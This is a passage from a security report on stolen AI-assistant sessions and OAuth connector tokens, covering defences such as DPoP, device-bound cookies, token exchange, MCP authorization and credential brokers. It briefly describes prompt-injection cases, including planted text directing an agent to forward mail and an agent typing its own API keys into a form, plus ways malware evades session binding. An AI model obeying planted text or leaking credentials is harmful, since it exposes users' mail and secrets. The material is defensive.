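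The same research shows why an employer might overlook the connection. Claude has the same application identity in Slack for every user, whether the account is personal or belongs to a company. So Slack's consent page cannot warn Petra that she is connecting the wrong account, and its records do not show which account received the access. Bold, which sells software that monitors employees' devices, recommends such monitoring as the solution, but its description of the connector does not depend on that product.

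The claim about administrators is too strong, at least for Gmail and Drive. Google's documentation describes a page where administrators can see which outside applications have used company data, how many employees use each one, and what access it requested. They can block an application for everyone or for a department. If they restrict Gmail as a whole, any application they have not marked as trusted stops working and Google revokes its tokens. Petra's employer could do this without access to her Claude account.

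These controls have limits. Google lets employees connect any outside application by default, so administrators may never have looked at the list of connected applications. A new application typically takes a day or two to appear there, and changes to some settings can take up to 24 hours. If Claude connects to Gmail under one identity for all users, as it does with Slack, blocking it would also disconnect employees who use it through the company's own plan. An administrator who has approved Claude for that plan could not easily tell Petra's personal account from the company's accounts.

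Anthropic offers a narrower control for this case, described in *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise*. The setting stops outside Claude accounts from connecting to 21 services, including Gmail and Slack, with a company email address. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can use it. It does not disconnect accounts that employees connected earlier or notify administrators when it blocks someone. A company that turned it on in September would still have had to look for existing connections through Google.

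No public evidence shows that a thief used a stolen Claude session to read company mail. Anthropic's email mentions only drained usage and unauthorised charges, and *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) likewise describes attackers who used up paid AI allowances. VentureBeat's summary goes a little further, but an account can have access to Gmail without the thief using it. The inference that a thief could reach company mail is still sound, because Zenity's researchers showed that whoever controls a Claude account also controls its connectors.

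The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that thieves have not read mail through a stolen Claude session. Google would see requests from an application Petra had approved. Her Claude history would show the thief's questions, but the thief could delete those chats. People who sell cheap AI access have little reason to read a stranger's mail, although they could sell the same account to someone who has a reason to.

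An infected computer often gives the thief an easier way into the mailbox than the connector. Okta found Google tokens on ten times as many machines as Anthropic tokens, and a working Google session gives direct access to the mailbox, including attachments. The connector adds most risk when the thief has no Google session, for instance if Petra uses Claude at home but has never signed in to her work mail there. If she has done both on the infected computer, disconnecting Claude would not end the stolen Google session, and her employer would still have to cancel it.

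## Making a stolen session useless: binding, expiry, revocation and recovery

Anthropic cancelled the stolen Claude sessions only after thieves had started using them. Several defences can make a copied session useless sooner, sometimes before the thief can try it. They mostly work by making the credential expire quickly or tying it to a private key the thief doesn't have.

Expiry is the oldest of these defences. A thief who copies a one-hour access token can use it for an hour at most, but an agent usually has a refresh token too, and a thief who copies that can keep getting new access tokens. Netskope's *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026) reports that most of the large platforms agents connect to keep credentials valid until somebody revokes them. Platforms that do set a limit often count only the time a credential goes unused, so an agent that runs every night never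 reaches it.

### DPoP: a signature on every request

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a way to tie OAuth tokens to a key. Their method is an internet standard, RFC 9449. It uses a key pair: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. If Petra's coding agent used DPoP, the exchange would run like this:

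1. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When the agent asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a proof, which is a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The server issues an access token that names the key, typically by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of it.
4. The agent signs a new proof for every request it makes. The proof covers the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
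5. The service checks the signature, then checks that it came from the key the token names. If anything doesn't match, it refuses the request.

A thief who copied only the token cannot complete step 4. A thief who also captured a proof could reuse it, but only for the same type of request to the same address, and only during the seconds or minutes that the service accepts it. A service can prevent this reuse by storing each proof's identifier and rejecting any repeat. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always practical when many servers share the work.

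For programs on a user's device, DPoP requires the authorization server to bind the refresh token to the same key. Applications that run on a vendor's servers must already present their own secret with a refresh token, so DPoP does not bind those tokens. It would therefore have added little protection to the refresh tokens in Drift's database, because the vendor held the secret as well as the tokens.

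How well binding protects a token depends on where the program keeps its private key. The malicious package codexui-android copied the file in which Codex stores its login. A bound token in that file would have been useless to the package's author if the private key had been in a security chip, but if Codex had saved the key in the same folder, the package could have copied it too.

The service also has to check the proof. Fett and colleagues expect that a service that doesn't support DPoP would accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token, so DPoP doesn't protect a company at services that haven't been updated. DPoP also doesn't protect fixed API keys, such as the one in Petra's complaint-sorting script.

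### App-Bound Encryption

DPoP protects OAuth tokens but not the cookies in Petra's browser. In 2024, Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome. It encrypts cookies and other sensitive data so that, in principle, only Chrome can decrypt them, and other programs running under the same user's account can't.

Okta reports that infostealer developers quickly found ways around Chrome's cookie encryption. Chrome has to decrypt a cookie before using it, so malware can try to make Chrome decrypt it, or read the cookie from memory afterwards. The keychains that some coding agents use have much the same weakness. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. All three work on Chrome's newer defence, so they have an interest in this claim, but the keychain cases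 support it.

App-Bound Encryption still stops malware that only copies files. Other malware has to interfere with the browser, which security software is more likely to notice.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Google's newer defence, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), limits the damage when malware copies cookies by making the copies expire quickly. It became available in Chrome 145 for Windows, which Google began releasing on February 10 (Google, 2026). Google turned the feature on gradually, which may be why Ackerman and colleagues say it was publicly released in April with Chrome 146.

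Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, explains the exchange between browser and website. For Petra, it would go like this:

1. Petra logs in, and the website offers to bind her session.
2. Chrome creates a key pair in her computer's security chip and sends the website the public key. The private key cannot leave the chip.
3. The website gives Chrome a short-lived cookie in addition to the normal session cookie.
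4. When the short-lived cookie expires, Chrome pauses Petra's next request and asks the website for a new one. The website replies with a challenge, a value for Chrome to sign.
5. Chrome signs the challenge with the private key, receives a new cookie and sends the paused request.

Petra doesn't notice any of this. DPoP requires a signature for every request, but DBSC requires one only when the cookie needs renewing, so a thief can use a copied cookie until it expires. In return, a website can adopt DBSC without changing how the rest of its pages check cookies.

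Websites also have to allow for browsers that cannot bind a session. According to Google's developer guide *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome sometimes falls back on a long-lived cookie if the website has set one. This keeps users from losing access, but a thief with a copy of that cookie could imitate the fallback. To prevent this, the website needs to remember which sessions it has bound and refuse to accept only the long-lived cookie for those sessions.

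Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of the Google sessions that DBSC protected, but they give no figures.

### Which AI services bind sessions

Google accounts have the widest protection. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on May 28 that binding was on by default for Workspace users on Windows. Android Authority's *The Chrome browser is getting a big safety upgrade* (2026) adds that personal accounts were getting it too. Gemini uses the same Google login, so binding should also protect Gemini sessions in a supported browser.

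Google binds sessions by default but doesn't require binding. Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* explains that existing sessions stay unbound until the user signs in again, and that sessions in unsupported browsers remain unbound. Administrators can block unbound sessions from chosen Workspace applications, but only in desktop browsers and after a grace period. The block doesn't cover mobile apps or programs that connect directly to Google's services.

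Microsoft's equivalent for company accounts, Token Protection, ties a long-lived sign-in token to a registered device. Everywan's *The warning came from Anthropic, not from your antivirus*, an IT reseller's summary of Microsoft's documentation from August 2026, says Token Protection is generally available for installed applications. In browsers, where thieves stole the Claude sessions, it is available only in preview, for a few web applications used to manage Microsoft's cloud.

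Few other websites had adopted DBSC by late 2026. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, describes one of the first deployments outside Google, at a web security service. The company offered binding at every login from September 1, and three weeks later 67.7% of active sessions were bound. Its users are mostly developers and security professionals, so another website might get a quite different figure.

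Vercel announced its own DBSC rollout in November. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company is going slowly, partly because connected OAuth applications created many special cases. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, said that only Chrome on Windows and Mac supported DBSC and that Vercel was working on a less secure substitute for other browsers. Vercel is also preparing DPoP for its command-line program, which a browser defence doesn't cover.

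There is no public sign that Claude or ChatGPT binds its browser sessions. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an optional setting that shortens ChatGPT sessions and alerts users to logins. Shorter sessions give a thief less time, but a stolen cookie still works on any computer until the session ends.

### What malware can still do on the infected computer

Malware cannot copy the private key out of a security chip, but it can often get the chip to sign with that key. W3C's draft web standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that any program running as the user will probably be able to request signatures, so an attacker can keep using the session while the malware is on the computer. Fett and colleagues describe a similar attack on DPoP, in which hostile code inside a program signs proofs and sends them to the attacker's machine as they are needed.

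Binding still makes theft harder. The W3C editors point out that malware has to act on the victim's computer, where defenders can more easily detect it. Binding also makes stolen sessions harder to sell, because a seller cannot put a bound session in a log for a buyer to use days later. The seller would have to keep control of the infected computer and supply signatures whenever the buyer wanted access.

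Binding can fail completely if the malware has tampered with the browser before Petra logs in, because it can then bind her session to a key the attacker controls.

Single sign-on can also give malware a way around session binding. Suppose Petra's session with her identity provider is bound to her laptop, and malware runs there for a few minutes. The malware starts a login to her AI assistant. Because Petra is already signed in, the identity provider approves the login without further checks. The malware can then bind the new assistant session to its own key and copy both off the laptop.

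Under the W3C draft's solution, the assistant accepts only the key that the identity provider already trusts. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues listed this among Google's future improvements. Until both the assistant and the identity provider support it, binding the single sign-on session does not fully protect the assistant.

### How long a thief could use each credential

Suppose Petra logs in at noon on June 1. An infostealer copies her credentials at noon on June 4 and then removes itself, and somebody buys the log a week later. If nobody notices the theft, the thief or the buyer has this long:

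| Copied credential | Thief who acts at once | Buyer a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie for a fixed 30-day session | 27 days | 20 days |
| One-hour access token with 40 minutes left | 40 minutes | None |
| The same token plus a 90-day refresh token that renews with each use | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| DBSC cookie that lasts ten minutes | Up to ten minutes | None |
| DPoP tokens with the private key in a security chip | None | None |

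The one-hour token is a greater risk than the 30-day session if its refresh token is stolen with it. The session cookie would give the buyer 20 days of access. The refresh token could obtain new one-hour tokens throughout those 20 days and would keep working afterwards, until somebody revokes it or it goes unused for 90 days.

Some services cancel each refresh token as soon as a program uses it. If Petra's agent and the thief both hold the same token, whichever uses it second presents a cancelled token, and the service can end the grant. But if Petra has stopped using the agent, the thief can keep renewing without a conflict.

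Binding doesn't stop an attacker from using the credentials through malware that remains on the laptop. If the malware stayed for five working days and the laptop was on for eight hours a day, the attacker would have 40 hours of access.

Malware could also sign DPoP proofs with future dates and send them to the thief before it was removed. These would be of limited use because each proof contains the hash of a particular access token, so it works only for the 40 minutes that token has left. The thief could use another prepared proof to redeem the refresh token, but would have no proof containing the new access token's hash. A service can block prepared proofs by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

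### Why signing out may not end access

When Petra signs out of an ordinary browser session, the server deletes its record of the cookie, which then stops working everywhere.

Many access tokens are self-contained, with the user's identity, what the token allows and the issuer's signature all included. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, which is faster, but it may then keep accepting Petra's token after she has signed out. If she received a one-hour token at ten o'clock and signed out five minutes later, a copy would still work until eleven. Most of the readable self-contained tokens in Okta's batch of infostealer logs lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but some kinds of token can last for months or years.

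Microsoft's continuous access evaluation shortens this delay. Participating services, at first mainly Microsoft's mail, chat and file services, receive news of certain events and then reject the affected tokens early. Everywan lists the events:

- An administrator deletes or disables the account.
- Somebody changes or resets the user's password.
- Somebody turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
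- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

News of a revocation can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. The access tokens in this system can last up to 28 hours instead of about one. A company that reacts quickly to a theft is better off with this system, but if nobody notices the theft, a thief who has only the access token could use it for up to about 27 hours longer.

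An infected computer is not on the list. Everywan points out that an infection has to be reported to Microsoft's identity service, and that the report can reach it only through the user's risk rating. But SharePoint Online, Microsoft's file service, doesn't act on risk ratings, and continuous access evaluation doesn't cover guest accounts, which outside consultants often use.

An administrator who suspects theft should revoke the user's sessions directly rather than remove the user from a group, because a group change can take up to a day to reach every service.

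Security products can also send each other alerts in a common format, the Shared Signals Framework. If the antivirus program on Petra's laptop found an infostealer, it could alert her identity provider. Okta's version then lets administrators end her sessions across connected applications through a feature called Universal Logout.

This works only if the antivirus program recognises the malware, the company has connected that program to the identity provider, and the AI service accepts the order to end the session. Even then, it would not end a session on a Claude account that Petra had opened herself.

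### Address lists and signs of reuse

An allow-list works even if nobody has noticed the theft, because it rejects a copied token the first time it arrives from an unapproved address. This is how Okta kept out an attacker with a stolen Drift token. An attacker can use a proxy to evade a check for impossible travel, but the proxy must also be inside an approved network to get past an allow-list.

The list of approved addresses has to protect the service the thief would connect to. Petra's assistant reads her mail from the vendor's servers, so the mail service must accept the vendor's addresses. If a thief replayed her assistant session and asked for her mail, the request would reach the mail service from an approved address. Her employer would also need to restrict which addresses can reach the assistant, and staff who work at home would then have to connect through the company's network.

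Companies can also look for reuse of a stolen session, such as its appearance on a different device. Okta's product rechecks a session when its network address or device changes. Ackerman and colleagues consider such detection reactive and say that persistent attackers could often avoid it. It also causes false alarms because people regularly change networks.

Agents make unusual activity harder to judge because they work at night and their workload can change suddenly. An agent may be idle for days and then read a thousand files because somebody gave it a large task.

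The number of tokens also makes theft harder to detect. Netskope estimates that an agent holds around ten OAuth grants, so a company with 1,000 employees and five agents per employee would have 50,000 tokens to watch. If its monitoring wrongly flagged one token in a thousand each day, staff would get 50 false alarms a day, or about 1,500 a month. With one real theft a month, almost every alert would be false.

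Netskope recommends recording what each agent normally does and looking for departures from it. This should work best for agents with narrow jobs. The pump manufacturer's nightly code-review agent has no reason to open anyone's mail, so even one attempt would be suspicious.

Everywan argues that the Claude thefts came to light because the thieves used up a visible allowance. This is its own inference, but Everywan is right that a stolen mail session has no usage allowance to exhaust. High usage alone does not prove theft. Gridinsoft advises users who have received no warning to first compare their usage with their own work, signed-in devices and Claude Code authorisations.

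### What to do after a theft

The first warning may go to an employee rather than the company. Everywan notes that Anthropic's email could land in a personal inbox, leaving the employee to decide whether to forward it. It recommends making clear that nobody will get into trouble for reporting such an email.

Recovery should then generally follow this order:

1. **Clean the device.** Disconnect the infected computer and remove the malware before signing in again. Otherwise the malware can copy the new session, along with any new password typed there. If nobody can be sure the malware is gone, reinstall the operating system.
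2. **End every session.** Do this for the AI service, the identity provider and the email account.
3. **Revoke connector grants.** Remove the AI tool's access in the mail, file and code services themselves, then reconnect only what is needed.
4. **Replace every secret the tool could read.** Include API keys, cloud credentials and passwords in connected files or past conversations, as well as anything saved on the infected computer.
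5. **Review what was done.** Check the AI account and every service connected to it for changes the thief may have made.

Someone with a second, clean device can use it to end the sessions before the scan finishes. Gridinsoft recommends this for Claude users who have received Anthropic's warning. Doing so cuts the thief off sooner and is safe as long as nobody signs in on the infected computer.

Ending every session can take more than one step. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions* describes a button that signs the user out of Claude in browsers, phones and desktop applications. The user has to delete Claude Code tokens in a separate setting. ChatGPT has a list of active sessions, but SecurityWeek reports that it isn't available for accounts linked to a company's single sign-on. An administrator would have to end the sessions on those accounts.

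People sign in to Claude with a Google login or a link sent by email, so a thief who can still read Petra's mail could request a new link and get back in. Malwarebytes recommends removing the malware first, then changing the email password, signing out other devices and turning on two-factor authentication.

Revoking the connectors may be necessary even after a password change, which may not cancel any tokens a coding agent saved on the infected computer or any connections the thief added from inside the account. A thief with only a session cookie probably never saw the connector tokens themselves, because Anthropic keeps those on its own servers.

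Replacing secrets comes after the first three steps because a thief who still has access could read the new ones. Petra's employer would need to list everything her assistant could open and search those files and conversations for keys and passwords, much as Cloudflare did with its support cases after the Drift theft. SOCRadar's *Anthropic Links Claude Session Theft to Infostealer Malware* (2026) advises replacing secrets from a clean device and warns that developers' computers may also hold SSH keys and credentials for publishing packages.

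The review matters because some of the thief's changes can survive the earlier steps, as the file sharing in Zenity's test would have. Petra's employer should look for shared files, scheduled agents like the one in the AgentForger attack, new API keys and mail-forwarding rules, as well as unfamiliar charges. It should save the logs on the first day, because the thief may delete conversations and some services keep records only briefly. According to Engadget, Anthropic advises Claude users to add their payment card again only after removing the malware and securing their email.

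## Giving AI agents their own limited identities

After a theft, Petra's employer has to work out which actions were Petra's, which were her assistant's and which were the thief's. If the assistant uses Petra's login, the logs list all of them under her name. Since 2025, standards groups and identity companies have been developing an alternative in which each agent has its own identity and fewer permissions than the person it works for.

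In October 2025, South argued that agents should stop impersonating users and act under authority that users have explicitly delegated. Companies have been slow to follow. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* likewise reports that most agents have no distinct identity and inherit existing permissions. A shared key can be worse than a user's login because, if five agents use one key, the company cannot tell them apart in the logs or cancel the key for one without stopping the other four.

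### What a delegated token contains

Suppose Petra asks her assistant at ten o'clock to compare two pump specifications in the company's file storage. A delegated token for this task could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the file service does with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Petra | Applies her access rights, so the assistant cannot open a file that she cannot |
| Acting agent | The specification assistant | Logs it beside Petra's name, and can apply stricter rules to it |
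| Audience | The file service | Rejects a token issued for any other service |
| Scope | Read files in the specifications folder | Refuses to edit, delete or share anything |
| Expiry | 10:15 | Refuses the token after that time |
| Bound key | A fingerprint of the assistant's public key | Refuses requests without a signature from the matching private key |

In the usual token format, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the user and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the agent cannot change a field without invalidating the signature.

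A thief who copied this token without the private key could not use it. If the service did not support key-bound tokens, such as those DPoP provides, the thief could read specifications until 10:15 but could not open Petra's mail.

In practice, it may be hard to make the scope this narrow, because many services offer only broad permissions, such as reading all of a user's files. Ganesan points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets an application describe a permission in more detail, but it helps only where the service supports it.

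The delegated token also improves the log, which would record that the specification assistant read the files for Petra. The entry would be the same if a thief had replayed Petra's session and asked the assistant for the files, so an investigator would still have to check where the request to the assistant came from.

### Trading the user's token for a delegated one

The assistant can obtain the delegated token through token exchange, a standard way to trade one OAuth token for another. Based on the description by Otsuka and colleagues, it would work like this:

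1. Petra signs in, and the assistant receives a token that represents her.
2. When it needs the files, the assistant sends the authorization server her token together with its own credential.
3. The server checks both and decides whether this agent may do this for Petra.
4. The server issues a new token that names both of them and works only at the file service.
5. The assistant uses the new token there and never sends Petra's original token to the file service.

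If the server requires the agent's own credential in step 2, a thief who has copied only Petra's original token cannot complete the exchange. An attacker inside the assistant vendor's servers might find both the credential and the token, as the attackers did at Drift, and could then request new tokens until somebody noticed.

### Approval by the employer's identity provider

Token exchange is simplest when one authorization server covers both the assistant and the service. Petra's file storage may come from another company, whose authorization server does not automatically accept her employer's decisions. The usual solution is a consent page, where Petra approves the connection herself. At Vercel, an employee used such a page to give Context.ai access to a work account.

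The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, lets the employer's identity provider give the approval instead. A JWT is a common format for signed tokens. The exchange has five steps:

1. Petra signs in to the assistant through the company's single sign-on.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for a grant to use the file service on her behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's rules, including Petra's groups and role, and signs the grant if they allow it.
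4. The assistant presents the grant to the file service's authorization server.
5. That server checks the signature, finds Petra's account and issues an access token.

The Model Context Protocol documentation tells services to find a user's account by a stable identifier in the grant, and to use an email address only to match older accounts. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, a stranger could impersonate an employee with only their email address. Under the protocol, the address comes inside a statement signed by the identity provider, so a stranger cannot supply one.

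MCP adopted the grant as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable on June 18, 2026, according to AI Beat (2026). It became generally available on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans on August 24, according to Proser's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA*. WorkOS, which sells login software, lists connectors for ten services, including Slack, Notion and Atlassian.

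The Model Context Protocol announcement says the extension makes it easier to keep personal and work accounts apart, because employees no longer choose an account when they connect a service. This is true of connections made through the extension, but Petra could still have connected a personal Claude account to her work mail through the ordinary consent page. Her employer would have to block that route as well.

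Ganesan also points out that the grant depends on the user's login and carries no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on. A thief who replayed Petra's session with the identity provider could open the assistant and find every approved connector already working.

### Permissions that can only narrow

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent. Security engineers apply a simple rule to this: each handover may keep or remove permissions but never add any. In Petra's case, the permissions could shrink like this:

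| Who | Services | Permitted actions | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | Mail, files and code | Everything her job requires | She leaves the company |
| Her assistant | Mail and files | Read specifications, draft messages | 5 p.m. |
| A translation agent | Files | Read one specification | 2 p.m. |

The translation agent cannot open the code repository, even though Petra can, because the assistant that called it has no access there. If an attacker planted a line in the specification telling the translation agent to forward Petra's mail, the agent could not do so because it has no permission to read her mail.

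South describes two ways to enforce the rule. In the first, the assistant uses token exchange to request a more limited token for the translation agent. This takes an extra step each time, but the company can control and cancel access in one place. In the second, the assistant adds restrictions to a copy of its own token and passes it on without contacting the server. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits allow this. The second way is faster, but if the company cancels the assistant's access, it can't quickly cancel copies already passed on.

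South suggests limiting the number of operations such a token allows. If the translation agent's token covers a single file read, a thief who copies the token after that read can't use it, even if nobody has cancelled it. The service has to count the operations for this to work.

Long chains are much harder to check. Suppose the translation agent asks an agent at another company to look up technical terms, and that agent calls a fourth. The last service in the chain would have to confirm every handover back to Petra, and Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for doing so. Services also name their permissions differently, so a program cannot easily tell whether one company's "view documents" is narrower than another's "read files".

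Token exchange can record the earlier agents in a chain, but its standard requires services to base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and to treat the earlier agents only as information. A company can avoid much of the problem by allowing only one handover, within its own systems.

### The state of MCP authorization

Many of these agents connect to services through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the number at the start of the year. This figure includes automated downloads, so it does not show how many people use MCP.

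The protocol's rules have tightened since its first version. The June 2025 revision required an assistant to name the server for which it wants a token, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for others, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change log. The revision of July 28, 2026 was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026). Three of its rules affect agents' identities:

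- **Registration.** Earlier versions encouraged services to let any program register itself. South warned that this created anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. The protocol now prefers that a program identify itself by a web address, where the service can read a description of it.
- **Origin of replies.** The assistant must record which authorization server it contacted. If a reply names a different one, the assistant must reject it.
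- **Permissions in stages.** An assistant should start with few permissions. If it attempts something they don't cover, the server refuses and lists what it needs, and the assistant can ask for more.

As a side effect, the third rule can leave an agent with permissions it no longer needs. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that an assistant request its earlier permissions along with the new ones, so that it does not lose access it still needs. Suppose Petra's assistant starts with permission to read files and later needs to edit one. Its next token allows both reading and editing, and every later token may do the same. An agent that works for weeks could gradually collect broad access unless its developer makes it give up permissions it has finished using.

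The protocol still uses bearer tokens by default. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance, the requirement to name the target server gives full protection only if the authorization server supports it. The rules also cover only the connection between the assistant and the MCP server. In October 2025, South found that the next connection, from that server to a service such as Salesforce, often relied on custom code.

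Otsuka and colleagues criticise MCP for having no separate check for each tool, so an agent that signs in to a server can use everything the server offers. Their criticism applies to servers that ask for one permission and check nothing further. A server can now require a separate permission for a dangerous tool, but its developer has to set this up.

South describes a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth for agents that work through a browser, outside MCP. The company that runs an agent would sign the agent's web requests. A website could then recognise the agent's provider, but it could not learn from the signature what Petra had allowed the agent to do.

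### Workload identity and copies of an agent

Workload identity suits agents that don't work for a particular user, such as the pump manufacturer's nightly code-review agent. It would replace the agent's fixed key with a short-lived credential for the running program.

The best-established system is SPIFFE, an open standard, with a companion program called SPIRE that issues credentials. SPIRE runs on each of the company's machines. When the review agent starts, SPIRE checks details such as the software image it came from and the service account it runs under. If these match what the company has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically. Another program on the same machine cannot get the agent's certificate just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production together with OAuth.

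Workload identity also partly answers the objection that copies of an agent can share one identity. A company may run thousands of copies at once, all with the same model and instructions. If they share one API key, nobody can tell which copy deleted a file. Workload identity can give each running copy its own credential, so the logs can record which one acted.

SPIRE's checks do not stop an attacker who can start another copy of the approved software under the same service account, because that copy would pass them. They also do not stop an attacker who can run code inside a genuine copy, much as the intruding agents did at Hugging Face.

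Petra's employer could not check an agent on a vendor's servers this way. An internet draft called AIMS, which combines workload identity with OAuth, is meant to help agents prove who they are and whom they work for. In April 2026 its section on security considerations still read "TODO Security". By November, according to Ganesan, it belonged to a working group of the IETF, the main internet standards body, and was still unfinished.

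### Brokers that keep secrets from the model

An agent can leak any credential it can read. Okta's researchers watched an agent type its own API keys into an enquiry form. A broker, sometimes called a token vault, prevents this by holding the keys and tokens in a separate program.

Suppose Petra's coding agent needs to create a pull request. It sends the request to the broker with a reference to the credential it needs. The broker can add the token and call GitHub itself, or it can return a short-lived token for that one request. The first method is safer because the agent never receives a token, so planted text can't make the agent print it. This kind of broker would have protected the keys that researchers extracted in the Comment and Control attacks.

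A similar program can help with older services that accept only an API key. South describes a gateway that checks an agent's own token and then replaces it with the service's API key. The service receives only that key, so the company needs the gateway's log to find out which agent made a request.

If planted text fools an agent, a broker won't stop it, because the broker adds a valid token to any request the agent makes. Rules in the broker can help, for instance by refusing messages to outside addresses. Ganesan also notes that the secrets inside a broker are still bearer tokens and that no standard covers the approach. A broker that serves a whole company also becomes a tempting target, much as Drift's token database was.

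### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan, an independent researcher, combined several of these ideas in a design published in November 2026. The design builds on the passkey, a login method that keeps a separate private key for each website on a person's device. The browser restricts each key to its own site, so a fake site cannot obtain a login for the real one. An agent cannot use passkeys by itself because each login needs a person's touch or fingerprint.

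The Agent Authenticator would be a separate program that holds keys for agents in secure hardware. If Petra's coding agent needed access to the company's code store, the process would be as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key pair in the laptop's security chip, for that agent and that code store only.
2. The authenticator shows Petra a mandate in plain language. This is a statement of which services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need her approval, whether it may hand work to other agents, and when the permission ends.
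3. Petra signs the mandate with her own passkey, and the code store keeps a record of it.
4. For a routine action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The code store checks it again and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.
5. For an action on the approval list, such as publishing a package, the authenticator first sends a summary to Petra's phone. Her approval covers that one action and nobody can reuse it.

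The software that runs the agent, not the model, determines which service a signature is for. It reads the service's identity from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey. Planted text could send the agent to an attacker's server, but the authenticator would have no key for that server.

Each signature also includes a number that must be higher than the one before. If someone managed to copy a key and two agents used it, the numbers would eventually repeat or go backwards, and the service would cancel the credential.

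Services could set rules according to how well a key is protected. Ganesan defines four levels, from 0 for keys in ordinary software to 3 for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A package registry could require a person's approval and level 2 protection, which needs a security chip, before accepting a new release. The authenticator would also keep a signed record of every request it approved or refused. Each entry would link to the previous one, so a missing entry would be noticeable.

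Ganesan compared the design with five past attacks and predicted that it would have blocked three, including the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm, and contained the other two. The prediction about Nx seems optimistic because it relies on the malware finding no credentials on disk. That would be true only if the developer's own tokens, and those for every service that had not adopted the system, had also been removed.

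The paper lists the design's limits openly:

- Nobody has built a full version, so there are no results on speed, cost or ease of use.
- The security analysis is informal. Ganesan plans to check the protocol with formal verification tools.
- Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked the security chip for a signature. The authenticator would try to sign only for agents that it had helped start, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat this check.
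- Planted text could still make an agent misuse any service its mandate allows.
- Services and identity providers would have to accept the new signatures. For those that did not, the authenticator would use a broker and ordinary tokens.

### What official and industry bodies ask for

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and the US National Security Agency published joint guidance with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the full text. On identity, it asks organisations to:

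- give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates;
- keep a register of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key that is not on it;
- replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is finished;
- check permission for every request, and not only when the agent starts;
- stop agents from changing their own permissions, and give every approved delegation an expiry time and a record;
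- have system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

The guidance illustrates the danger with an imaginary purchasing agent that has broad access to finance, mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

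The agencies want agents to present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, which the bearer tokens used in ordinary MCP connections do not provide. They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already go beyond that limit, and using an assistant to read customers' mail probably does too. The guidance does not rank its many recommendations, so it gives a small company little help in deciding what to do first. A register and expiring credentials seem a sensible start, since a company can introduce both without waiting for new standards.

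In the United States, NIST has so far set out questions rather than requirements. Otsuka and colleagues describe a February 2026 concept paper that covers five subjects: authenticating agents, authorizing them, proving who did what, controlling prompt injection, and governance. It gave no instructions for putting these into practice. A separate government programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began the same month to turn such work into common standards.

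OWASP lists "identity and privilege abuse" as one of its ten main risks for agents. Otsuka and colleagues say the entry covers agents that exploit chains of delegation or inherit somebody else's role. The list gives ways to reduce each risk but does not define a way for agents to identify themselves.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has formed working groups on authentication for agents and on delegation in online shopping, according to Ganesan. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already has the user sign an instruction and then the specific purchase, which gives the seller evidence that the user approved it. If the user has authorised a purchase in advance, the agent can approve it when it meets the user's exact conditions.

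### Where the 76% and 17% figures come from

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions it needs. In one survey, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege, which appears to show a very large benefit. Teleport (2026) announced in February that over-privileged systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times as high.

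The figures come from *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) by Teleport, which sells access controls for computer systems and AI agents. A market research firm commissioned by Teleport interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025.

Teleport does not give the size of the two groups, but its other results allow an estimate. It found that 70% of organisations gave AI more access than a person in the same role would get. If these are the over-privileged organisations, there were about 144 of them and 61 others:

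- 76% of 144 is about 109 organisations.
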